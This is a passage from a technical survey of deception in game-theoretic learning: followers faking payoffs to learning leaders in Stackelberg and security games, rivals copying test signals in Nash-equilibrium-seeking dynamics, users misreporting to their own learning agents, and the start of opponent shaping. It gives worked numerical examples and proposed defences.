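Security games limit what a lying attacker can achieve, because the defender always prefers more coverage at the site of the attack and the attacker always prefers less. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) removes this restriction and lets the follower imitate any payoffs. One of its examples, with a number filled in, shows how much the follower can gain by doing this. The leader chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

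| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

The leader wants to play Top as often as possible without making the follower choose Right. Against an honest follower, the leader plays Top 90% of the time. The follower plays Left and earns 0.1, and the leader earns 0.9. If the follower acts as though Right were worth 0.9 to it, the leader can play Top only 10% of the time, so the follower earns 0.9 and the leader earns 0.1.

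Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most that the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. If the leader plays the mixed strategy $x$ and the follower responds with $j$, the condition is

$$u_{\text{leader}}(x, j) \;\ge\; \max_{y}\, \min_{\ell}\, u_{\text{leader}}(y, \ell)$$

The lie works like a threat. The follower responds to $x$ as it wants the leader to expect, and it punishes any other strategy that might tempt the leader away. Careless threats could expose the lie, because no set of payoffs would explain them. But Birmpas and colleagues show how to compute, in polynomial time, a payoff table that leads an unsuspecting leader to any outcome that meets the condition. If several strategies are equally good for the leader under the false payoffs, the follower can usually adjust those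 payoffs so that only one strategy is best, with an arbitrarily small loss to itself.

The follower's best lie can leave the leader with more than its maximin value. In Nguyen and Xu's example, a couple would rather go out together than apart, but the leader prefers the opera and the follower prefers basketball. If the follower is honest, they go to the opera, where the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. By pretending to want basketball whatever the leader does, the follower gains the advantage of committing first. They then go to basketball, where the follower gets 2 and the leader gets 1, which is still above the leader's maximin value of 2/3.

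These results assume that the leader starts with no knowledge that would rule out the false payoffs. Birmpas and colleagues disregard what the follower loses while the leader is learning, as do Gan, Guo and colleagues.

### Making lies unprofitable

A defender can protect itself by deciding in advance how to use what it learns. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls such a plan a *policy*. The policy assigns a defender strategy to each type the attacker may appear to be, and the attacker knows the policy before choosing which type to imitate.

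In the main example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas, north or south, and a poacher is equally likely to be selective or unselective. A selective poacher gains 3 from an unguarded north and 1/3 from an unguarded south. An unselective poacher gains 1 from either area if it is unguarded. Either type loses 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 for a catch in the north and 0.99 for a catch in the south, and loses 1 if the poacher succeeds.

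The ranger's best plan against a selective poacher is to patrol the north three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average gain of zero. The best plan against an unselective poacher is to patrol each area half the time. A selective poacher therefore imitates an unselective one and hunts in the north, for an average gain of 1. The ranger's average gain is then zero against both types.

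The remedy is a tiny change to the plan for unselective poachers. The ranger patrols the north slightly more than half the time, so that a truly unselective poacher goes south. This lowers the ranger's payoff against such a poacher by only 0.005. But a selective poacher would have to go south too to keep up the pretence, and would lose 1/3 on average. The selective poacher therefore does better by being honest, and the ranger's average payoff rises from zero to 0.2475.

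Finding the best policy is much harder when there are many types. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast method for general Stackelberg games can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best payoff, where n is the number of types. With 50 types, that is about 2%. The problem becomes easy if the leader may choose at random between several plans for each type and considers only policies under which the follower always does best by reporting its true type.

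For security games, Gan, Guo and colleagues give a fast method for finding a defender policy that works with any finite list of attacker types. They rate a policy by the share of the defender's payoff against an honest attacker that it preserves in the worst case. If the defender has no such list, they suggest a simpler policy that steers the attacker towards a random choice among equally attractive sites. An honest attacker is indifferent between these sites, but a lying attacker can no longer count on getting the one it wants.

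Both groups found that deception did little harm in ordinary random games. In Gan, Xu and colleagues' simulations, a leader who believed everything usually earned nearly as much as against an honest follower. Some lies even help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a follower who pretends to like mutual cooperation as much as exploiting a cooperator can get both players to cooperate. Gan, Guo and colleagues also found only marginal losses until they added, to every list of possible attacker types, one whose gains were exactly the defender's losses. The unprotected defender then did far worse, though the best policy sometimes recovered almost all of the loss. The harm from deception therefore depends largely on whether the defender would believe the most useful lie, and in security it is natural to believe that an attacker wants only to do damage.

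A policy also works only if the attacker knows it and believes that the defender will stick to it. No policy can earn more than the maximin value against an attacker who really wants to do as much damage as possible. The calculations assume that a liar keeps up the pretence forever, but a real attacker could wait until the defender has finished learning and then strike wherever it likes. If the follower can imitate any payoffs, as in Birmpas and colleagues' model, the best policy seems very difficult to compute.

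### Pretending to make mistakes

Systems for protecting wildlife don't usually assume that poachers calculate perfectly. They fit a statistical model of imperfect human choice to the attack data. In the models that Nguyen and Sinha study, the probability of an attack on site $i$ with coverage $x_i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{f(x_i,\,\theta)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_j,\,\theta)}}$$

where $f$ measures how attractive the site is and the defender estimates $\theta$ from past attacks. The best-known version is *quantal response*, in which people choose better options more often but not always. A perfectly rational attacker can exploit this by making deliberate mistakes. After each round, the defender updates its estimate and plans new patrols. The attacker works out how each possible attack would change the estimate, how the new estimate would change the patrols, and which series of attacks would earn the most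 over all the rounds.

In random games with 12 sites and four rounds, an attacker who knew that the defender used quantal response earned 1.03 per round on average, compared with 0.03 at the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. If the defender instead used one of two more complex models, an attacker with the same plan earned 0.41 or 0.20. But an attacker who planned for the most complex model did worse than at the equilibrium when the defender used quantal response. Nguyen and Sinha therefore recommend that an attacker who doesn't know the model assume a simple one.

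These figures probably overstate what the attacker gains by deception. The defender at the Stackelberg equilibrium correctly expects a rational attacker, but the learning defender fits a model of an attacker who makes mistakes. Even without deception, a rational attacker might do better against the learning defender than at the equilibrium, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the wrong model from the effect of deception. The gain per round was smaller in eight-round games than in four-round games because later attacks have less influence on what the defender learns. Nguyen and Sinha leave to future work a learning method that resists such deception.

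Defenders can also mislead attackers, most obviously with decoys. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a deceptive leader whose follower learns by trial and error, favouring actions that have given it high payoffs or that it has rarely tried. The leader first gives the follower a high payoff for one action, then switches to a strategy under which that action is good for the leader but no longer the follower's best choice. In games whose payoffs meet certain conditions, this gives the leader a higher total payoff than the Stackelberg value would.

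## How can one player distort another's search for an equilibrium?

Most of the targets discussed so far knew their own payoffs. A firm that sets a price often doesn't know how many customers it would lose by raising it, so it has to experiment by raising the price slightly, lowering it slightly, comparing the profits and moving in the better direction. A rival that knows the timing of these tests can change its own price at the same moments. The firm then sees the combined effect of two price changes and attributes all of it to its own change.

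*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of deception among players who use *equilibrium-seeking dynamics*, learning rules that look for a Nash equilibrium through constant small tests.

### Learning from small tests

In the simplest version, firm $i$ follows two equations:

$$x_i(t) = u_i(t) + a\sin(\omega_i t), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} = \frac{2k}{a}\,\text{profit}_i(t)\,\sin(\omega_i t)$$

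Here $x_i$ is the price that the firm charges and $u_i$ is its current estimate of the best price. The sine wave is the test signal, which moves the price up and down by a small amount $a$ at the frequency $\omega_i$. The second equation updates the estimate. Profit that the firm earns while the test holds the price up pushes the estimate up, and profit that it earns while the test holds the price down pushes the estimate down. The constant $k$ sets the speed. (Tang and colleagues use costs instead of profits, which reverses the sign.)

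To see why this works, suppose there are two firms. For small tests, firm 1's profit is roughly

$$\text{profit}_1(u) + a\sin(\omega_1 t)\,\frac{\partial\,\text{profit}_1}{\partial x_1} + a\sin(\omega_2 t)\,\frac{\partial\,\text{profit}_1}{\partial x_2}$$

The firm multiplies this by $\sin(\omega_1 t)$, and over time most of it averages out. The first term vanishes because a sine wave is negative as often as it is positive. The last vanishes because two waves with different frequencies keep drifting in and out of step. In the middle term, the square of the sine averages one half, which leaves

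$$\frac{du_1}{dt} \approx k\,\frac{\partial\,\text{profit}_1}{\partial x_1}$$

So the firm raises its profit without knowing the formula for its profit curve. If all the firms do this, their prices settle close to a Nash equilibrium in many games. According to *An extremum seeking algorithm for monotone Nash equilibrium problems* (2021), players in the standard set-up observe only their own costs, not each other's actions.

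Tang and colleagues compare the test signal to an encryption key, since the firm uses the same signal to put a question into its price and to read the answer out of its profit. Now suppose that firm 2 has firm 1's key. It adds a copy of firm 1's signal to its own price:

$$x_2(t) = u_2(t) + a\big(\sin(\omega_2 t) + \delta\sin(\omega_1 t)\big)$$

The number $\delta$ is the *deception level*, the size of the copy relative to the original. Firm 2's price now moves partly in step with firm 1's tests, so the effect of that movement no longer averages out:

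$$\frac{du_1}{dt} \approx k\left(\frac{\partial\,\text{profit}_1}{\partial x_1} + \delta\,\frac{\partial\,\text{profit}_1}{\partial x_2}\right)$$

Firm 2's own learning is unaffected, because the copy has the wrong frequency to disturb it.

### Two firms and a hundred customers

In Tang and colleagues' main example, 100 customers always buy from one of two firms. They prefer firm 1, and firm 2 attracts five of them for each unit by which it undercuts firm 1. Both firms have costs of 30 per item, so

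$$\text{profit}_1 = \big[100 - 5(x_1 - x_2)\big](x_1 - 30), \qquad \text{profit}_2 = 5(x_1 - x_2)(x_2 - 30)$$

A firm's *reaction curve* gives its best price for every price the other might charge. For firm 1 this is $x_1 = 25 + x_2/2$, and for firm 2 it is $x_2 = 15 + x_1/2$. The curves cross at the Nash equilibrium, where firm 1 charges 43.3 and earns about 889 and firm 2 charges 36.7 and earns about 222. (One caption in the paper gives firm 1's price as 50, but the paper's formula gives 43.3.)

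Suppose that firm 1 tests this equilibrium by moving its price by a whole unit.

| Firm 1's test | Firm 1's profit if firm 2 keeps its price | Firm 1's profit if firm 2 copies 79.3% of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit up | 884 | 941 |
| 1 unit down | 884 | 835 |

If firm 2 keeps its price fixed, neither raising nor lowering the price is better for firm 1, so it stays where it is. If firm 2 copies each price change that firm 1 tests, raising the price looks clearly better to firm 1. Firm 1's profit figures are all correct, since firm 2 doesn't alter them, but firm 1 wrongly attributes the whole change in profit to its own price.

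It therefore raises its price. Firm 2 responds with a higher price of its own, and the two eventually settle at

$$x_1 = 30 + \frac{40}{3 - 2\delta}, \qquad x_2 = 30 + \frac{20}{3 - 2\delta}$$

| Deception level | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.25 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 960 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
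| 0.75 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 889 | 889 |
| 0.793 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 2,000 |

Firm 2 doesn't know these formulas either, so it can't calculate the level it needs. Instead, it sets itself a profit goal and adjusts the level by feedback:

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \varepsilon\,(\text{goal} - \text{profit}_2)$$

As long as its profit is below the goal, it copies more of the signal. With a goal of 1,000, the level settles at 0.793.

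Firm 2 earns four times as much through deception at a level of 0.793 as it could by openly announcing a price. Its best announcement is a price of 40, to which firm 1 would respond with 45, and firm 2 would earn 250. Under the deception, firm 1's price is far from a best response. If firm 2 kept its price at 44.1, firm 1 could cut its own from 58.3 to 47.1 and earn about 1,457 instead of 828.

### What the target gets wrong

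Tang and colleagues sometimes describe the deceived firm 1 as acting as though its sales were higher than they are, and sometimes as though buyers liked firm 2 less than they do. A simpler reading of the equations is that firm 1 has its sales right but underestimates how many customers a higher price would drive away. Without deception, firm 1 stops adjusting its price when its sales equal $5(x_1 - 30)$, because each unit added to the price loses it five customers. When deceived, it stops when its sales equal $5(1-\delta)(x_1 - 30)$. At $\delta = 0.793$, it acts as though it would lose about one customer per unit instead of five. During the tests it does lose only about one, because firm 2's price follows most of the way.

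Whether the belief is false depends partly on the deception level. If firm 1 raises its price permanently, firm 2's best response is to raise its own price by half as much. Firm 1 then loses two and a half customers per unit of its price increase in the long run, which is the loss it infers from its tests when the deception level is 0.5. Its profit therefore peaks at that level, and the outcome is the same as if it had announced its best price and let firm 2 respond. Firm 1 overestimates how far firm 2 will follow only when the level is above 0.5.

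Both firms gain from any level of deception between 0 and 0.75. Tang and colleagues call this *benevolent deception*, a term from research on human-computer interaction. They also give a three-player example in which the first player deceives the third and all three end up with lower costs. A small amount of deception is benevolent whenever moving the equilibrium slightly in the deceiver's favour also benefits the others. In the two-firm market, though, the customers are worse off. They buy 100 items whatever the prices are, and at a level of 0.5 they pay 45 per item on average, up from about 41.

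### The deceptive Nash equilibrium

The deceived players settle at a *deceptive Nash equilibrium*, defined formally as a stable resting point of the averaged equations with the copied signal included. This point is often also a true Nash equilibrium of another game, in which the target has the payoffs implied by its distorted tests, as in the two-firm market at a level of 0.793.

On a graph of the two prices, the deception rotates firm 1's reaction curve. The curve becomes

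$$x_1 - 30 = \frac{x_2 - 10}{2 - \delta}$$

Under deception, firm 1's reaction curve is a straight line that passes through the point where firm 1 charges 30 and firm 2 charges 10, at every deception level. At that point neither price has a marginal effect on firm 1's profit, so copying the tests changes nothing. At other points, a higher deception level makes firm 1 respond more strongly to firm 2's price. Firm 2's reaction curve stays in place, so the point where the two curves cross moves along it. Firm 2 therefore picks a point on its own reaction curve, whereas a leader that announces its price picks a point on the other firm's curve.

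In other games the curve shifts without rotating. In another of Tang and colleagues' examples, the target's reaction curve is $3x_1 + x_2 = -7$. If the other player copies its tests, the curve becomes

$$3x_1 + x_2 = -\frac{21 + 4\delta}{3 + \delta}$$

which is parallel to the original. These simple movements occur because the payoffs are quadratic, which makes the reaction curves straight. With more complicated payoffs, deception can bend the target's curve and even create several equilibria where there was one.

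### Stability and greed

Tang and colleagues prove that the players end up near a deceptive Nash equilibrium under fairly general conditions. Without deception, the averaged learning process must converge exponentially to a unique Nash equilibrium. The players must use different test frequencies. The deceiver's goal must be *attainable*, meaning that some deception level achieves it, the learning process is stable at that level, and the feedback corrects small errors around it. If the tests are also small and fast enough and the deceiver adjusts the deception level slowly enough, the players' actions and the deception level converge exponentially to a small region around the deceptive equilibrium.

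In the proof, the tests are so fast that only their average effect matters, the prices adjust more slowly, and the deception level changes so slowly that the prices have almost settled before it moves much. In the simulation of the two-firm market, the tests move the price by only 0.05 and repeat more than 1,000 times per unit of time.

The guarantee applies only if the players start close enough to the deceptive equilibrium, and this is harder to achieve when the deceiver has a higher profit goal. In the two-firm market, learning is stable for any deception level $\delta$ below 1.5. At 1.5 the two reaction curves are parallel, so they never cross. Firm 2's profit is $2000/(3-2\delta)^2$, so a profit goal of 1,000 puts $\delta$ about 0.7 below 1.5, but a goal of 100,000 puts it only 0.07 below. A small overshoot could then carry $\delta$ past 1.5, after which the prices would rise without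 limit.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a greedy deceiver can earn any profit in this market, however high. That result follows from the equations, but it is impossible in a real market because firm 2 already has all 100 customers at a level of 1, where it earns 2,000. It could earn more only if firm 1 had negative sales.

In some games, the deceiver's gain is limited even in theory. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the deceiver's cost is 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and reaches its minimum of −4.83 at a deception level of 5/9. If the deceiver targets a lower cost, no level can achieve it, and the feedback keeps raising the level until it passes 5/3, where learning becomes unstable.

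### Immune games

When the deceiver copies the target's signal, it adds a multiple of $\partial\,\text{profit}_1/\partial x_2$, the marginal effect of the deceiver's action on the target's profit, to the slope the target infers. If this effect is zero wherever the actual slope of the target's profit in its own action is zero, the target's reaction curve doesn't move, and the target is immune.

The example with the shifting curve needs only a small change to become immune. Tang and colleagues raise one coefficient, which measures how directly the deceiver's action affects the target's cost, from 4/3 to 7/3. The reaction curves and the Nash equilibrium stay the same, but the curve under deception is now

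$$3x_1 + x_2 = -\frac{21 + 7\delta}{3 + \delta} = -7$$

for every level at which learning remains stable.

Such games are rare, because the coefficients have to match exactly. No choice of costs, demand or customer preference can make the two-firm market immune. At its Nash equilibrium, firm 1 gains about 67 for every unit firm 2 adds to its price, so a copied test always gives firm 1 a false reading. An immune player can still suffer indirectly when someone deceives a player who isn't immune.

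### Random tests and larger markets

A regular wave is easy to copy once a rival knows its frequency. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) replaces the wave with a random signal that fluctuates around zero. This signal has no frequency to learn, so the deceiver has to measure it as it happens, and also has to know its size and how the target turns it into a test. The deception then works as before. The players' random signals average out unless one player copies another's, and copying adds the same extra term to the target's inferred slope.

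The stability result is somewhat weaker, since the players stay near the deceptive equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1 as the random signals get faster. But the paper gives an explicit range of deception levels that keep the system stable for games with quadratic payoffs in which each player's own action affects the slope of its payoff more than all the other players' actions combined. For the two-firm market, the formula guarantees stability up to a level of 1, below the true limit of 1.5.

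Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, extend the price example to any number of firms. They treat the market like an electrical circuit in which sales are currents and each product has a resistance $R$, so that its appeal to buyers is $1/R$. A target deceived by firm $k$ sets its price as though that firm's product had an appeal of

$$\frac{1 - \delta_k}{R_k}$$

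A positive level of deception makes the target underestimate the competition and charge too much. A negative level, where the deceiver moves its price in the opposite direction to the test, makes the target overestimate the competition and charge too little. The distortion is $\delta_k/R_k$. At the same level, a firm with a more appealing product deceives more strongly because its price changes move more customers. With only one deceiver, learning remains stable for any level between −1 and 1, regardless of the number of firms.

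*Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda, 2026) applies the method beyond prices, to systems such as wheeled robots and spacecraft, which can move only in certain directions at any moment. The deceiver mixes the target's control signal into its own, so whenever the target tests one of its directions, the system also moves in one of the deceiver's directions. If the deceiver mixes in a small enough amount of the signal, a stable equilibrium shifts but remains stable.

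### How likely is it that a rival knows the signal?

A rival could plausibly copy a test signal that is a regular wave, because the signal is part of the price and a rival who can watch the price closely can work out the frequency. The timing doesn't have to be exact. If the copy is out of step with the original, its effect is multiplied by the cosine of the phase difference, so an error of 60 degrees halves the effect and it disappears only at 90 degrees. The feedback can make up for a weaker effect by raising the level.

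*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that a deceiver doesn't need an exact copy of its target's random test signal. The players choose a new random test each round. The deceiver's reading may be noisy, distorted or sometimes missing, and may be only a rough view of the target's action. Only the reading's average correlation with the test matters. If the reading arrives in half of the rounds, the effect is half as large, and the deceiver can compensate by doubling the size of the copy it adds to its own actions. But a larger copy makes those actions swing more widely, so the deceiver has to stay further from the limits on them. The players also settle less precisely, and too large a copy can make learning unstable.

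In one example, two players divide their demand between two shared resources, and the deceiver gets a noisy reading in 75% of the rounds. The target ends up using less of both resources, which lowers the deceiver's cost from about −8.1 to −9.3. Deception can help the deceiver in this way only if each player's cost depends on the other's action.

The simulations also include three defences. The first delays the deceiver's reading by one round. In the second, after the reading has leaked, the target secretly reverses its test half the time. In the third, it draws a new test. Each defence removes the correlation between the reading and the actual test, and the players return to near the honest equilibrium.

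The last two defences are useless if the deceiver reads the test from the target's action, because by then it is too late to change the test. Protection then depends on the order of moves. If both players act at the same time and the target draws a fresh random test each round, the deceiver has nothing to copy. A test that follows a regular wave gives no protection, since past prices reveal the next movement, and a random test that drifts slowly gives little, since a slightly late reading is still nearly right. A rival who can respond to a price before customers do can copy any test.

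A target that can see the deceiver's price has another way to avoid being deceived. Firm 2's price also contains firm 2's own test signal, so the two prices never move exactly together, and firm 1 could use the difference to estimate the effect of each price separately. The equilibrium-seeking rule doesn't do this because it uses only the firm's own profit and test signal.

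## What happens when several players deceive at once?

In the two-firm market, firm 2 deceived firm 1 by adding a copy of firm 1's test signal to its own price. Firm 1 can do the same to firm 2, and Tang and colleagues call the result *mutual deception*. Each firm then sees its rival's price move in step with its own tests, so it underestimates how many customers it would lose by charging more.

### Two deceptive firms

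Let $\delta_1$ be the level at which firm 1 copies firm 2's tests, and $\delta_2$ the level at which firm 2 copies firm 1's. The prices settle at

$$x_1 = 30 + \frac{20(2-\delta_1)}{(2-\delta_1)(2-\delta_2)-1}, \qquad x_2 = 30 + \frac{20}{(2-\delta_1)(2-\delta_2)-1}$$

In Tang and colleagues' example, firm 1 wants a profit of 1,200 and firm 2 wants 1,800. Both adjust their deception levels by feedback until they reach these goals, and the levels settle at 0.459 and 0.848. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes when only one firm deceives, at the same level as before.

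| Who deceives | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| firm 1 only | 44.8 | 39.6 | 1,096 | 250 |
| firm 2 only | 60.7 | 45.3 | 715 | 1,176 |
| both | 69.8 | 55.8 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

Firm 2's deception alone would cost firm 1 about a fifth of its profit. When firm 1 deceives firm 2 in return, it more than recovers this loss, and firm 2 gains too. Each deception makes its target charge more, and each firm benefits when the other charges more. The 100 customers pay an average of 60 per item instead of 41. The result looks like price-fixing, although the firms have made no agreement.

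Both firms badly underestimate how many customers they would lose by raising their prices. With the rival's price fixed, either firm would lose five customers for each unit it added to its price. Firm 1 acts as though it would lose 0.8, and firm 2 as though it would lose 2.7. If firm 1 cut its price to 55.8 and firm 2 didn't react, firm 1 would sell to all 100 customers and earn 2,580. Each firm is best-responding in a game that only it believes in. Hypergame theory covers such situations more generally.

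### When the deception levels settle

Mutual deception has to meet three conditions to be stable. First, the prices must settle when the deception levels are held fixed. In this market, that requires both levels to be below 2 and

$$(2-\delta_1)(2-\delta_2) > 1$$

If firm 1 is honest, firm 2 can deceive at a level of up to 1.5. If firm 1 deceives at 0.459, firm 2's limit drops to about 1.35. Either firm alone could safely copy the other's tests in full, at a level of 1, but if both did, prices would rise without end.

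Second, some pair of levels must give both firms the profits they want. Third, the two feedback loops must correct small errors even though each firm's adjustments also change the other's profit. Near the resting point, raising a level by 0.01 has roughly the following effects.

| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 deceives slightly more | +20 | +20 |
| Firm 2 deceives slightly more | −31 | +72 |

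Suppose firm 2 overshoots. Its profit is then above its goal, so it reduces its level. Firm 1's profit is below its goal, so it raises its own level, which pushes firm 2's profit up further and makes firm 2 cut back faster. The errors therefore die out. Formally, every eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, with signs reversed and each firm's row scaled by its speed of adjustment, must have a negative real part. As with a single deceiver, the firms must also start close enough to the resting point and adjust their levels slowly.

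Tang and colleagues also describe a second kind of feedback, which responds to the current shortfall in profit as well as the accumulated total. It dampens the swings on the way to the resting point, which might otherwise reveal the deception.

In their work on markets with many firms, Tang and colleagues show that the first requirement is met if the squares of all the deceivers' levels add up to less than 1. The two firms above just meet this condition, with a sum of 0.93. A market can remain stable without meeting it, as in a three-firm example where a single deceiver settles at a level of 2.486. If several firms deceive the same target, their effects add up, each weighted by the appeal of the deceiver's product. Two rivals who push the target in opposite directions can therefore cancel each other out and leave it with a correct estimate.

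### Fixed goals and free choices

The table of small changes also shows that either firm would earn more if it alone deceived more, so the outcome isn't an equilibrium in how much to deceive. The firms stop there because they have reached the profits they set in advance, and different profit goals would lead to a different outcome.

This market has no such equilibrium. While both levels are below 1, both firms have customers, and the formulas for their profits are

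$$\text{profit}_1 = \frac{2000\,(2-\delta_1)^2(1-\delta_2)}{\big[(2-\delta_1)(2-\delta_2)-1\big]^2}, \qquad \text{profit}_2 = \frac{2000\,(1-\delta_1)}{\big[(2-\delta_1)(2-\delta_2)-1\big]^2}$$

Each firm's profit rises with its own level of deception, whatever the other firm does. Without a limit, both firms would keep raising their levels, and prices would rise too, because the customers in this model buy 100 items at any price. If both levels were capped at 0.9, both firms would choose 0.9 and charge about 135 and 125. That would be an equilibrium in how much to deceive, but only because of the cap.

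### Lying to one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies a model in which the players choose their lies strategically. The motivating case is online advertising, where an advertiser tells a program how much it values a click, and the program bids in thousands of auctions against other advertisers' programs. The advertisers are the *users*, the programs are their *agents*, and a user may lie to its own agent.

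The game between users works as follows. Each user $i$ has a true type $s_i$, such as the real value of a click, and reports a possibly different type $p_i$ to its agent. The agents play the underlying game for $T$ rounds, and each tries to maximise the payoff that its user reported. The users then receive their average payoffs according to their true types:

$$U_i(s_i;\, p_1, \dots, p_n) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s_i, a^t)$$

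Here $a^t$ lists the agents' actions in round $t$. A user's only move is its report. Kolumbus and Nisan call the game *manipulation-free* if honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium among the users.

The agents are no-regret learners. Their play may cycle forever, but in the games that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, its long-run averages approach the only Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the users' reports. A user can therefore work out the long-run effect of a lie without following the agents round by round.

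One example is this game, with the row user's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is better than Top for the row user whatever the column agent plays. If the row user is honest, their agent learns to play Bottom, the column agent learns to respond with Left, and each user gets a payoff of 2.

Now suppose that the row user tells its agent that the top left corner is worth 5 instead of 1. The agent no longer sees Bottom as always better, and the agents' average play approaches a mixed equilibrium. If the column agent plays Left with probability $q$, the row agent is indifferent when

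$$5q + 3(1-q) = 2q + 4(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \tfrac14$$

In the same way, the column agent is indifferent when the row agent plays Top half the time. The row user now averages 3 in true payoffs. The more it exaggerates, the closer this average gets to 3.5, its Stackelberg value.

The column user can also lie, by reporting that the top left corner is worth almost 4 to it instead of 3. Its agent then prefers Right only if the row agent plays Top nearly all the time. If both users lie in this way, the agents end up at Top and Right almost always, and the users get close to 3 and 4. According to Kolumbus and Nisan, this is very nearly an equilibrium, since neither user could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report. Both users do better than if they had been honest.

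It is harder to say who is deceived here. The row user gives its agent a false goal, but that agent has no interests apart from the user's. The column agent learns correctly how often the row agent plays Top. The column user would be wrong only if it inferred the row user's real preferences from this behaviour. The lie works mainly as a commitment, because it makes the row agent do something that an agent given the true goal would soon learn to stop doing. The row user could publish its false report without losing anything, as long as it couldn't change the report afterwards.

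### When honesty survives

In other games, both users end up worse off when both lie. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms that each choose how much to produce (Cournot competition). With their numbers scaled up, the market price is 100 minus the total number of units, and each unit costs either firm 50 to make. Each firm reports a cost to its agent.

| Reported costs | Units produced | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
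|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 16.7 and 16.7 | 66.7 | 278 | 278 |
| 37.5 and 50 | 25 and 12.5 | 62.5 | 313 | 156 |
| 40 and 40 | 20 and 20 | 60 | 200 | 200 |

If firm 1 reports a cost that is too low, its agent produces more than would maximize the firm's profit given firm 2's output. But firm 2's agent responds by producing less, which raises firm 1's profit by more than the overproduction lowers it. Firm 1's best report is $50 - p_2/4$, where $p_2$ is firm 2's reported cost, so it reports 37.5 against an honest rival. Either firm would gain by lying alone, but when both choose their best reports, they both report 40 and each earns 200 instead of the 278 it would earn if both were honest, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

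Customers benefit from these lies, whereas the mutual deception in Tang and colleagues' market made them worse off. The results differ because the firms want different things from their rivals. A firm that competes on price wants its rival to charge more, and it can encourage this by charging more itself. A firm that competes on quantity wants its rival to produce less, so it produces more itself.

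Kolumbus and Nisan's results for three classes of games are as follows.

| Class of game | When honest reporting is an equilibrium | What happens if users lie in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| *Dominance-solvable*: removing inferior actions step by step leaves one outcome | never, if some user's Stackelberg value is above its honest payoff and it can report freely enough | both users may gain, as in the example above |
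| Two-firm quantity competition with linear costs and demand | only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway, or production costs both firms nothing | prices fall; both firms lose or break even, unless one drives the other out |
| *Opposing interests*: two-action games like matching pennies | only if both players use the same probabilities at equilibrium | both users get exactly what honesty would have given them |

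Ordinary matching pennies is manipulation-free, because both players show heads half the time. Kolumbus and Nisan change one payoff for each player, so that the row user gets 2 instead of 1 in one cell and the column user gets 3 instead of 1 in another. If both report honestly, the row user averages 1/5 and the column user 1/3. If the row user alone reports 1 instead of 2, it gets 1/3. If both report 1, they get 1/4 and 1/2, which is better for both than honesty, but each would then want to change its report again. At the equilibrium, the row user reports 3 and the column user reports 1/3, and they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

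In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and a person bidding directly can do no better than to bid the item's true value. The companion paper, *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), shows that honest reporting to a learning agent is a dominant strategy in first-price auctions, where people normally bid below their value, but that users have reason to misreport their values in second-price auctions. One reason is that the agents in a second-price auction don't settle on honest bids even if their users are honest. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) describes the outcome as a degree of tacit collusion, which lowers the seller's revenue. It also shows that when players can pay one another, a second-price auction in which none of them do so isn't stable.

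These results cover long-run behaviour in games where every pair of no-regret agents ends up with the same average behaviour. The users also need a lot of information, since firm 1 can't calculate its best report without knowing firm 2's. A more general version would let players choose the whole learning rule instead of only its goal. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) defines an equilibrium of this kind as a pair of algorithms from which neither player gains by switching.

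### Learners that steer each other

In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, users try to influence one another but their agents do not. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, a learning rule that makes the agents themselves try to influence one another. LOLA began a line of research called *opponent shaping*, in which an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what another agent learns.

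Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that define two agents' strategies, and let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be their expected total payoffs. A naive learner changes $\theta_1$ in whatever direction raises $V_1$ fastest, treating the other agent as fixed. A LOLA agent expects the other to take a naive learning step of its own and tries to raise the payoff it will have *after* that step. Its update is

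$$\Delta\theta_1 = \alpha\,\nabla_1 V_1 + \alpha\eta\,(\nabla_2 V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$$

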